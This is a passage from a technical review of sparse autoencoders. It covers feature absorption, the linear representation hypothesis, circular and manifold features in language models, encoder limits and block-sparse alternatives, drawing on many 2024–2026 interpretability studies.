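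Under these assumptions, a dictionary made of the true directions has almost no error if it has at least as many latents as there are features, the features almost never occur together, and their directions overlap very little. But other dictionaries can do equally well. The error is zero whenever the dictionary exactly reconstructs each feature that occurs alone, and it can do this by adding several latents, none of which matches a feature. With more latents than features, there are many such solutions, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary contains the true directions.

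Training can also get stuck before it reaches a perfect reconstruction. For example, with two features at right angles and two latents, one latent might respond equally to both features while the other never fires. The decoder then reconstructs each feature as an even mixture of the two. A much better solution exists, but no small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone reduces the error. Tang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck in this way at many points, and that hierarchies of features create some points where the result looks like absorption. Their loss has no separate sparsity penalty, so absorption could persist even if researchers removed the penalty that favours it.

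The theory covers a much simpler situation than a language model. It requires each of n features to be active on at most 1/n of inputs, so on average at most one feature is active at a time. Dictionaries for language models usually have dozens of active latents per token.

If researchers already know some of the features, they can reduce the ambiguity by tying a few latents to those features' directions, which Tang and colleagues call feature anchoring. In a synthetic test with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, anchoring raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries recovered none with or without anchoring, by a strict standard that required a cosine similarity above 0.95. On image embeddings, recovery rose from zero to 24%, but the researchers used averages over image classes both as anchors and as stand-ins for the true features. Like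 adding training text on a chosen topic, anchoring requires researchers to know in advance what they are looking for.

### Changing what training rewards

Matryoshka dictionaries are the best-tested remedy for absorption. They arrange the latents in nested groups, each containing the previous one, up to the whole dictionary. Training requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. In the earlier example, suppose the smallest group includes the parent latent but not the child latent. If the parent latent does not activate when the child feature is present, that group's reconstruction lacks the parent feature, so absorption increases that group's part of the loss.

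Shi and colleagues report that, in a comparison of dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka led on five of the eight *SAEBench* measures but was only middling at reconstruction for a given sparsity. Its drawback is that the first group is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries hedge. In the example, a first group with one latent would do best by mixing in some of the child feature. Chanin and colleagues used their analysis of hedging to propose an improved version. Also, because the design imposes a hierarchy, finding a hierarchy among the latents is not evidence that the network uses it.

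Some of the trouble may come from a poor choice of L0. According to Shi and colleagues, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 produces latents that mix correlated features, while too high an L0 allows other meaningless mixtures. They concluded that many commonly used dictionaries are too sparse. The best L0 also seems to vary within a network. In the first-letter experiment, the clearest latents appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. But nobody knows the correct L0 for a real network, and three of the four designs in the sanity checks failed even with the correct one. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions was not always the one at which latents fired on the right inputs.

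Another proposal is to replace sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active, how strongly they fire and what error remains. L0 leaves out the bits needed to identify each active latent. Identifying one takes about ten bits in a dictionary of 1,000 equally common latents but only one bit in a dictionary of two, so description length discourages splitting latents needlessly.

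Whether it also discourages absorption depends on the code. In the parent and child example, a code that records each latent separately needs 1.72 bits per input to specify which latents are active in the faithful dictionary and 1.60 bits in the absorbing one, so it still favors absorption. A code that accounts for how the two latents occur together needs 1.49 bits for either dictionary, so it favors neither.

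## What if concepts are not represented as single directions?

The synthetic tests of recovery all used activations built from fixed directions, so a correct dictionary always existed and the tests only measured whether training found it. In a real network, some concepts may not have a single direction. An SAE would still fit latents to them, and those latents could mislead a researcher even if training worked perfectly.

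The linear representation hypothesis concerns only how a network records the results of its computation, so it is compatible with nonlinear steps in the computation itself. Every useful network has such steps, because without functions such as the ReLU, a stack of matrix multiplications would collapse into a single one. For example, a network could take many nonlinear steps to work out that a passage is sarcastic, and then record the answer by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream.

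### Where the method assumes linearity

The decoder assumes the linear format described earlier, in which each concept has one direction, the contributions of different concepts add together, and the length of a contribution represents the concept's strength. The encoder adds the assumption that one matrix multiplication, followed by a threshold or by keeping only the largest values, is enough to tell which concepts are present. This added assumption could fail even in a network that fits the linear format.

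In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith doubted the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that all concepts are represented this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) credits him with distinguishing it from the weak version. Smith accepted that researchers had found many linear features but objected to treating them as typical of everything a network does. He also argued that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a deep search, yet contain no variable that encodes this reason.

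Researchers also disagreed about what "linear" rules out. Many early papers took it to mean that every feature is one-dimensional. Csordás and colleagues recount that, after the first reports of circular features, Chris Olah argued that directions were the more important part of the hypothesis. On this broader reading, a feature may fill a plane or a larger subspace and still count as linear. Olah wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear even in that sense.

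### Days and months on a circle

The days of the week and the months of the year are the best-known candidates for multidimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of place names might fail this test because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds might fail because a dog usually has only one.

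Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for features that aren't single directions. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes these activations formed. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score for irreducibility, meaning how hard a feature is to split into lower-dimensional ones. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The search found few other interpretable cases, and the researchers couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

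Researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them.

They then edited the activation at the word "Monday", using a linear probe to find the plane of the circle and moving the point in that plane to another day's position, such as Friday's. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a Friday prompt.

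The plane found from the SAE latents worked nearly as well at layer 8 of Mistral. Editing the probe's plane there put the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) 2.58 above the old answer's on average, compared with 2.01 for the SAE's plane. At layer 6, editing the SAE's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while editing the probe's plane had no useful effect. So the dictionary did contain the circle, but only as a group of latents.

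These edits show that the model reads the day from the plane, but not that it finds the answer by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, doesn't. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts the sum, 14, to February. When the researchers copied the internal representation of the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month.

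The circle of months was present at the word "August" but didn't appear at the end of the prompt until after the model had done the addition. The addition seems to involve other circles, which represent where the sum falls in cycles of 2, 5 and 10 (the position in a cycle of 10 is the last digit). Feucht and colleagues changed the models' answers by editing these circles, but they had to make the edits ten times larger than the natural values, so something else may also affect the answers. The result is evidence against the idea that models calculate with the weekday and month circles, but it gives no reason to go back to one dimension per feature.

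### Is the weekday circle continuous?

A circle could represent values between the days, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

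Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation halfway towards the next day and had the model predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an edit of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. So time of day has its own direction, nearly at right angles to the plane of the circle.

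The weekdays behaved more like seven separate states. Small edits near a day had little effect on later layers, while edits in the gaps between days had more. When a prompt left the model equally confident in two days, the activation stayed near one of them instead of moving into the gap, but it moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre, which fits the assumption that length represents strength. If this is right, one latent per day can identify the day, although a list of seven latents leaves out their order.

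Weekdays are an unusually favourable case for this view because there are only seven and each has its own word. Gupta and colleagues didn't test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also caution that researchers don't yet understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, or whether low sensitivity reliably indicates where real activations lie.

### Circles made of one-dimensional features

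A circle can arise even when every feature in it is one-dimensional. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. Each word was a separate yes-or-no feature with its own direction. With 1,000 dimensions available, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

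The months' order around the circle came from the text, where January appears more often alongside December and February than alongside August. The network saved capacity by giving words that occur together similar directions. This overlap helps more than it hurts, because seeing one of the words is evidence for the others. A linear decoder could still recover the individual months very accurately (R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Less overlap was necessary in a network with much more capacity, so the months' directions moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared.

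Other circles can't come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained one network on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and another to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two inputs tended to occur together. The networks still produced circles and a map, because the tasks required calculating with sines, cosines and coordinates. In the city network, keeping only the coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22%.

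These two explanations suggest different dictionaries. If the month circle in a language model comes from correlated words, twelve one-dimensional latents could be the right description. If the model calculates with a position on the circle, the plane containing the circle is a better unit. The proposed test is whether the arrangement follows how the words occur together in the data, but Prieto and colleagues left that analysis of large language models to future work.

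### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Circles still lie in linear planes, as Engels and colleagues point out, but Csordás and colleagues found a representation that violates the hypothesis more seriously. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a token in the same direction whatever its position, and recorded the position in the size of the token's contribution to the memory vector.

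A simplified example shows why this is a problem. Suppose that the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The memory for the sequence "c, a, c" is then

1·c + 0.1·a + 0.01·c = 1.01·c + 0.1·a

where the letters on both sides stand for the tokens' directions. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts it, and goes on to the next. An SAE could find the directions for "c" and "a" perfectly well. But its strength of 1.01 for "c" would look like a slightly stronger "c", when the extra 0.01 means that "c" occurred again in third place. No direction stands for "c in third place" alone.

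Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts by using each to replace a token in the memory and checking whether the network then output the altered sequence.

| Size of memory | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Position stored as magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
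| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear accounts fail completely for the two smallest networks, although those networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. The largest networks have a linear solution, but edits by magnitude also work on them, probably because the edits can imitate the way these networks close their gates one after another. Success with one kind of edit therefore doesn't show that a network uses only the corresponding format.

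This is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but it may not apply to language models. Storing by magnitude works only when a network needs the items in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers. They argued that large models are also short of space, because they must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. That makes similar formats possible, but it isn't evidence that language models use them.

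### Dense components and concepts with two directions

An activation can also be linear without being sparse. Suppose part of it varies on every token along 40 independent directions. A dictionary would typically need at least 40 active latents per token to represent that part, and the total allowed is often about 60. Such dense components are one suspected source of the error that remains in wide dictionaries, but nobody has shown how much of the error is dense or whether networks rely on it. If they do, the problem is the assumption of sparsity, and older linear methods such as principal component analysis might describe the dense part better.

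A concept's direction may also depend on the type of input. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied four models that place images and text in a shared space, including OpenAI's CLIP. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then found the latent in each that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The image and text directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Directions from two SAEs trained separately on the same type of input were closer together.

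A single SAE trained on both images and text tends to learn two latents for one concept. Forcing images and text to share one makes the reconstruction worse, so Lee and colleagues train separate dictionaries and match their latents afterwards. Their analysis assumes that features are linear within images and within text, so it isn't evidence against linearity itself. Shared directions seem to exist in other models, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures as well as text. A latent that tracks a concept in one type of input still needs to be tested on the other.

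### What the success of probes shows

The main reply to these cases is that linear methods often work. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites linear probes that detect sentiment or the state of a board game, and studies that changed models' behaviour by adding a direction to their activations. Even the work on base-10 addition used linear probes to find its circles. These results strongly support the weak hypothesis and are a good reason to try a linear method first. They support the strong hypothesis much less, because a search for directions can't reveal concepts stored in some other way.

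A failed linear readout is also hard to interpret, because a linear readout can do poorly even when the features are stored linearly. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in a single dimension, where the first adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. Each is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. However rare the features are, the best linear estimate of either one explains only half its variance. Applying a ReLU to the activation gives the first feature, and applying it to the negated activation gives the second, unless both are present and cancel. This explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99% when p is 1%.

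The same thing happened in the word-list experiments. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the standard that Prieto and colleagues set, while another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

### The encoder's own limit

Garg and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference between storing and reading features. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and at most k of its m features are active at once. They asked how large d must be for one linear map to read every feature to within a small error ε, whichever features are active. The required d grows nearly quadratically with k, as mentioned earlier, but only logarithmically with m.

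The square comes from adding up interference. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d. In the worst case, k active features all push a readout the same way, for a total of about k/√d. Keeping that below ε requires

d > k²/ε²

and keeping it below ε for all m features at once adds a factor of about log m. Garg and colleagues also proved that no cleverer arrangement does much better, even when the readout directions differ from the feature directions. Sparse optimisation, the search for the sparsest explanation, needs a width of only about k log(m/k), so doubling the number of active features roughly doubles that width instead of nearly quadrupling it.

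An SAE's encoder adds an offset and an activation function to a linear readout, but these don't greatly increase the number of features it can handle in the worst case. Garg and colleagues showed that the lower bound still applies when each feature is either present or absent and the task is to classify each one correctly.

Typical cases can be much easier. If the active features are chosen at random and have random directions, their interference partly cancels and grows with √k instead of k. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves that, for d² features of equal strength, thresholding then recovers exactly which features are active, with high probability, even when k grows almost in proportion to d. Features in real text aren't a random selection, since related ones occur together, and whether their interference helps or hurts depends on how the network has arranged them.

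Some rough numbers show what an encoder faces even in the easy case. Take 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, and 65,536 random directions, of which 60 are active at strength 1. The interference on each readout has a standard deviation of √(60/2,304), or about 0.16. With a threshold of ½, about 65 inactive features would appear active, more than the number that really are. Raising the threshold to ¾ removes nearly all these false alarms but misses about 6% of the active features. (A trained encoder can improve on this by choosing its readout directions and thresholds separately for each latent.)

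Sparse optimisation does better because it fits the features jointly. Once it has attributed part of the activation to one feature, it can subtract that feature's interference from the others' scores. A standard encoder computes each latent's score separately, and even TopK compares the scores only after computing them.

The gap looks modest on real activations, since the better search in the earlier work on reconstruction error barely lowered the unexplained variance. However, that test used fixed dictionaries that had been trained alongside simple encoders. A dictionary trained with a stronger encoder might learn different directions.

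### Better encoders and more stable answers

Whether a stronger encoder is desirable depends on which features the network itself can extract. Bricken and colleagues argued for a simple encoder partly on these grounds. But a network could separate overlapping features over several layers, so limiting the encoder to what one layer can extract may be too strict.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) instead judge encoders by whether separate training runs give the same dictionary and activate the same latents on the same input. They doubt that the usual encoder is expressive enough, because earlier research found that learning to imitate sparse optimisation required a specialised recurrent network even when the dictionary was known. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally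 well but activate different latents.

Their condition for avoiding this is that the dictionary D roughly preserves the length of a list of strengths z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees violates this condition, since strengths of (1, 1, 1) have a squared length of 3 but contributions that cancel. Checking every possible combination of latents would be impractical. Nelson and colleagues instead require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data, taken two at a time, and prove that the active latents are then nearly unique if those combinations are varied enough and the reconstruction is good.

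They also let latents take negative values, by keeping the k values with the largest absolute value. Ordinary SAEs often use two latents for a quantity that can vary in opposite directions, one for each direction. With these and other small changes to training, their dictionaries reconstructed activations better than standard TopK dictionaries and were more similar between runs. Dictionaries that recover a network's own features must be similar between runs, but dictionaries built on the same wrong assumption about the format of those features could also be similar.

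## What does a list of separate features miss about how they are arranged?

Even with a better encoder and more stable training, a dictionary would still describe each activation as a list of active latents and their strengths. Researchers call this a "bag of features" because the list doesn't show how its entries are related. For example, it doesn't show that "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "apostrophe".

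Latents are related to one another by the angles between their directions. The next layer starts by taking dot products with the activation, so two latents at a small angle have similar effects on that layer. The angles may therefore help explain why a network treats some inputs alike.

### Does it matter where a feature sits?

Jake Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, uses a thought experiment to test whether a list of features explains a layer's activation space. Suppose one person has a perfect dictionary for the layer, with no reconstruction error and a clear description of every latent. She gives the descriptions to a colleague, who has to build a working copy of the activation space. If superposition fully explains the space, he can use any large set of nearly perpendicular directions, because features overlap only because there are more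 of them than dimensions.

Mendel argued that this copy would contain less information than the original and be harder for the network to use. She could also send the decoder matrix, but a table of numbers that nobody understands explains no more than the network's own weights do.

Mendel's main evidence was the circle of weekdays. The weekdays have similar directions, as expected, but they also lie in calendar order, which superposition doesn't predict. Superposition does predict some shapes, such as the pentagon in the toy network with five features, but not which feature goes to which corner. Two-dimensional maps of latent directions also show related latents close together, whereas a random arrangement would show no pattern. Mendel thought this structure was probably important for the network's computation. He left open whether a future theory would add to superposition or replace it,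 or whether there would be no such theory and researchers would have to explain each shape separately.

One objection is that the arrangement may only reflect which features occur together. The small network trained on word lists put the months in a circle for that reason, without calculating anything with them. A reader of Mendel's essay replied that a full table of correlations nearly determines the arrangement, so supplying one would concede Mendel's point. I think both can be right, because the arrangement carries information and some of that information is about the text.

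 Showing that the network uses the arrangement takes an experiment that changes it.

### A quantity on a curve

Suppose a network represents the numbers 1 to 100 on a half-circle of radius one, with the number n at an angle of 1.8n degrees. A dictionary has eleven latents for this half-circle, pointing at the positions of the numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The dictionary reconstructs 43 exactly by combining the "around 40" latent at strength 0.71 with the "around 50" latent at strength 0.30.

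Nothing is missing from the reconstruction, but the list of strengths has lost the distances.

| Numbers | Distance between activations | Distance between lists of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 10 and 90 | 1.90 | 1.41 |

Each of these numbers activates one latent at strength 1, so every pair looks equally far apart. Labels such as "around 40" suggest an order only because the reader already knows the order of numbers. With an unfamiliar quantity, a researcher would see eleven unrelated latents. The list also makes simple operations look complicated. Adding 20 is a single rotation by 36 degrees, but describing it with latents takes nine separate rules, from "around 0 becomes around 20" to "around 80 becomes around 100".

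Three latents, pointing right, left and up, could also rebuild every number, but their strengths would add up to about 1.27 on average, compared with 1.01 for the eleven local latents and exactly 1 for a dictionary with one latent per number. An L1 penalty therefore favours cutting the curve into pieces.

Real dictionaries also change the arrangement. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, compared clusters of activations with the matching clusters of latent strengths in three small language models. They measured the mismatch that remained after the best shift, rotation and rescaling, where 0 means the same arrangement. The mismatch was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays and 0.40 to 0.61 for months. In the two smaller models, it was 0.52 to 0.63 for chemical elements and months.

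 Both sets of clusters had first gone through a compression step that can itself distort distances, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict when the next word won't fit, although its input contains tokens and no character counts. The researchers used prose that they had re-wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

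Of the 10 million latents in a crosscoder, researchers found ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. This curve is a manifold, a curved line or surface along which a quantity varies smoothly. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

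The model represents the counts along a curve through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their vectors stay similar in length. On one straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range of lengths. A linear probe still predicted the count very well (R² of 0.985), and that result alone could easily have suggested a single direction.

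The bending also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. An attention head multiplies the activations at two tokens by different matrices and takes the dot product of the results. In the residual stream, the directions for the current count and for the line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. One head's matrices rotate the curves so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds when the end of the line is near, whatever the width. Its output alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs does distinguish them.

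For the final decision on whether to break the line, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In this arrangement, a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Interventions support this account. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't.

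Gurnee and colleagues needed the dictionary to find all this. They first tried probes and interventions without it and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. But the latents were also confusing, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks and their differences became clear only on the re-wrapped text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up in open models, likewise reports cases where automatic descriptions of position latents fail. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with so many pieces a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly avoids working with so many pieces, but it takes a lot of research time and is hard for quantities that nobody knows how to parametrize.

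### Nine manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

The counting latents cover their curve fairly neatly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested whether that is typical, and distinguished three outcomes:

- capture, where one small group of latents is active all along the manifold and spans the subspace that contains it;
- shattering, where different latents cover separate stretches with almost no overlap;
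- dilution, where many latents overlap but no small group accounts for the whole.

In the half-circle example, the dictionary with three latents captures the curve and the one with a latent per number shatters it.

The researchers collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years, mostly with templates such as "They are 40 years old." They trained dictionaries of five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) at two widths and three levels of sparsity, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If a dictionary had captured the manifold, the explained variance would have levelled off at about as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. On average, it took many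 more latents to level off, which indicates dilution.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows two latents that fire at opposite ends of the temperature curve, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but a reader can't tell from them that the two latents belong to one scale.

Using many latents isn't always a fault, though. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries used some latents for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. This may describe the model well, since it also appears to do addition partly with cycles of 10. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one average position to the next and found that the model's outputs changed smoothly. They take this as evidence that the manifolds matter to the model's computation. But for weekdays, a gradual shift between discrete states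 could also change the outputs smoothly, and the earlier tests of this model found that its weekdays behave more like seven states than a continuum.

### How many latents can one manifold absorb?

If finer pieces always lower the loss, a growing dictionary might spend its new latents on manifolds it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget problem. A dictionary has N latents to divide among features, and feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. If it gets nᵢ latents, it adds Lᵢ(nᵢ) to the loss whenever it occurs. The best division makes the following sum as small as possible:

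p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

A simple on-off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. For a manifold, the loss might keep falling slowly, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose every feature behaves like this and that frequency falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get any latents at all grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. A single common manifold can be enough to reduce the number of features found. In one simulation where all the other features were simple, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

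Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the origin, adding latents kept reducing the loss up to dozens of latents for a circle and at least 10,000 for spheres in higher dimensions. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

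A likely reason is that a simple encoder can't isolate a short stretch of a curve when the feature's strength varies. Suppose a latent fires when its dot product with the activation exceeds 0.9. If the activation has length 1, the latent fires when the activation is within 26 degrees of its direction. At length 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at length 0.5 it never fires. Real features seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the worrying scenario.

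They also looked for crowding in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, since thousands of latents on one low-dimensional manifold should have near-identical neighbours. Few latents did, and in one dictionary, those with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour were paired with dead latents. InceptionV1, an image model, had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. The question remains open because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the typical shape of a manifold. The dilution in Llama shows that dictionaries use more latents than necessary to represent manifolds, but it doesn't show that manifolds take up most of the dictionary.

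### Putting the pieces back together

Researchers have tried to recover manifolds from finished dictionaries by grouping latents. Grouping them by direction revealed the circles of weekdays and months. In a comment on Mendel's essay, a co-author of that work reported that, of about 2,000 groups examined from Mistral 7B, only those two seemed clearly interesting. A basic weakness of the method is that latents that capture a manifold together may be nearly perpendicular, like the axes of a graph, and latents for distant stretches of one curve can point in very different directions.

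The alternative is to look at which latents fire together. Simple co-firing is misleading, because some latents fire on almost everything and some concepts just tend to appear in the same texts. Latents that shatter a manifold also *don't* fire together, since each takes over where another stops. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It gives each latent a state s of +1 (active) or −1 (inactive) and fits the probability of each pattern of states as proportional to

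exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The h terms account for how often each latent fires, and the J terms for the direct link between two latents after controlling for the others. A strongly negative J is as informative as a positive one, because it marks latents that exclude each other.

On nine latents from three known manifolds, these links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the manifolds more clearly than similarity of direction did. The earlier team had found the opposite when it compared direction with a different measure of co-firing, so the choice of statistic seems to matter. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping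 "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the statistics.

Nested dictionaries such as Matryoshka add a relation between general latents and specific ones. The resulting tree suits categories, but it can't represent a circle and it handles order badly. For example, a tree that first divides the numbers 1 to 100 at 50 puts 49 and 51 on different branches, even though they are close together. The Llama study included Matryoshka dictionaries among its five designs, and the nesting did not lead to compact capture.

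### Dictionaries built from blocks

Another approach, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into small blocks, often of three, and keeps the k blocks with the greatest total strength. The strengths within an active block can take any values, positive or negative, so one block can represent a whole circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on artificial sums of known manifolds. On average, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE.

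The artificial data follow the same assumptions as the block design, so this test favours blocks, and the results on real image models are more informative. In InceptionV1, each curve-detecting neuron covers a narrow range of orientations. SAEs also divide the full range among many latents, but a single block covered all of it. In DINOv3, a newer image model, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Blocks also gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations, partly because there are fewer active units to list. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits.

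*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) compared blocks against regrouping on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. It measured how much of each feature's variance its best match recovered.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents, grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
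| SAE latents, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping worked less well when features occurred together, because the statistics then merged separate concepts. Blocks avoided that problem but still split some manifolds, usually into two nearly perpendicular parts. Different manifolds split depending on the random seed, and every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

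Choosing the block size is harder. A three-dimensional block sometimes captured three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of their four selection rules matched features to blocks of the right size. In real image models, they found most features still spread over several blocks.

Other designs have similar problems. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) shows some striking shapes, but according to its appendix, selecting them took about an hour, and one of the first few unselected latents mixes words like "global" with words like "believe". *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that each design detects only the concepts whose geometry fits its assumptions. A block that contains a plane is therefore weak evidence that the network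 treats the plane as a unit.

### Local relations or the whole arrangement?

A dictionary contains the full arrangement of its latents, because its decoder matrix fixes the angle between every pair. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion of these angles. Researchers disagree about how much of this arrangement a person needs to know to understand the network.

An annotated list may be enough if only local relations matter. Listing each latent's nearest neighbours would restore the order of the numbers on the half-circle. In the counting task, the ten latents fully describe the count, apart from reconstruction error, and weights between pairs of latents describe what the attention heads do with it. Distant counts are also related, since their cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises again, but the heads mostly suppress the resulting interference.

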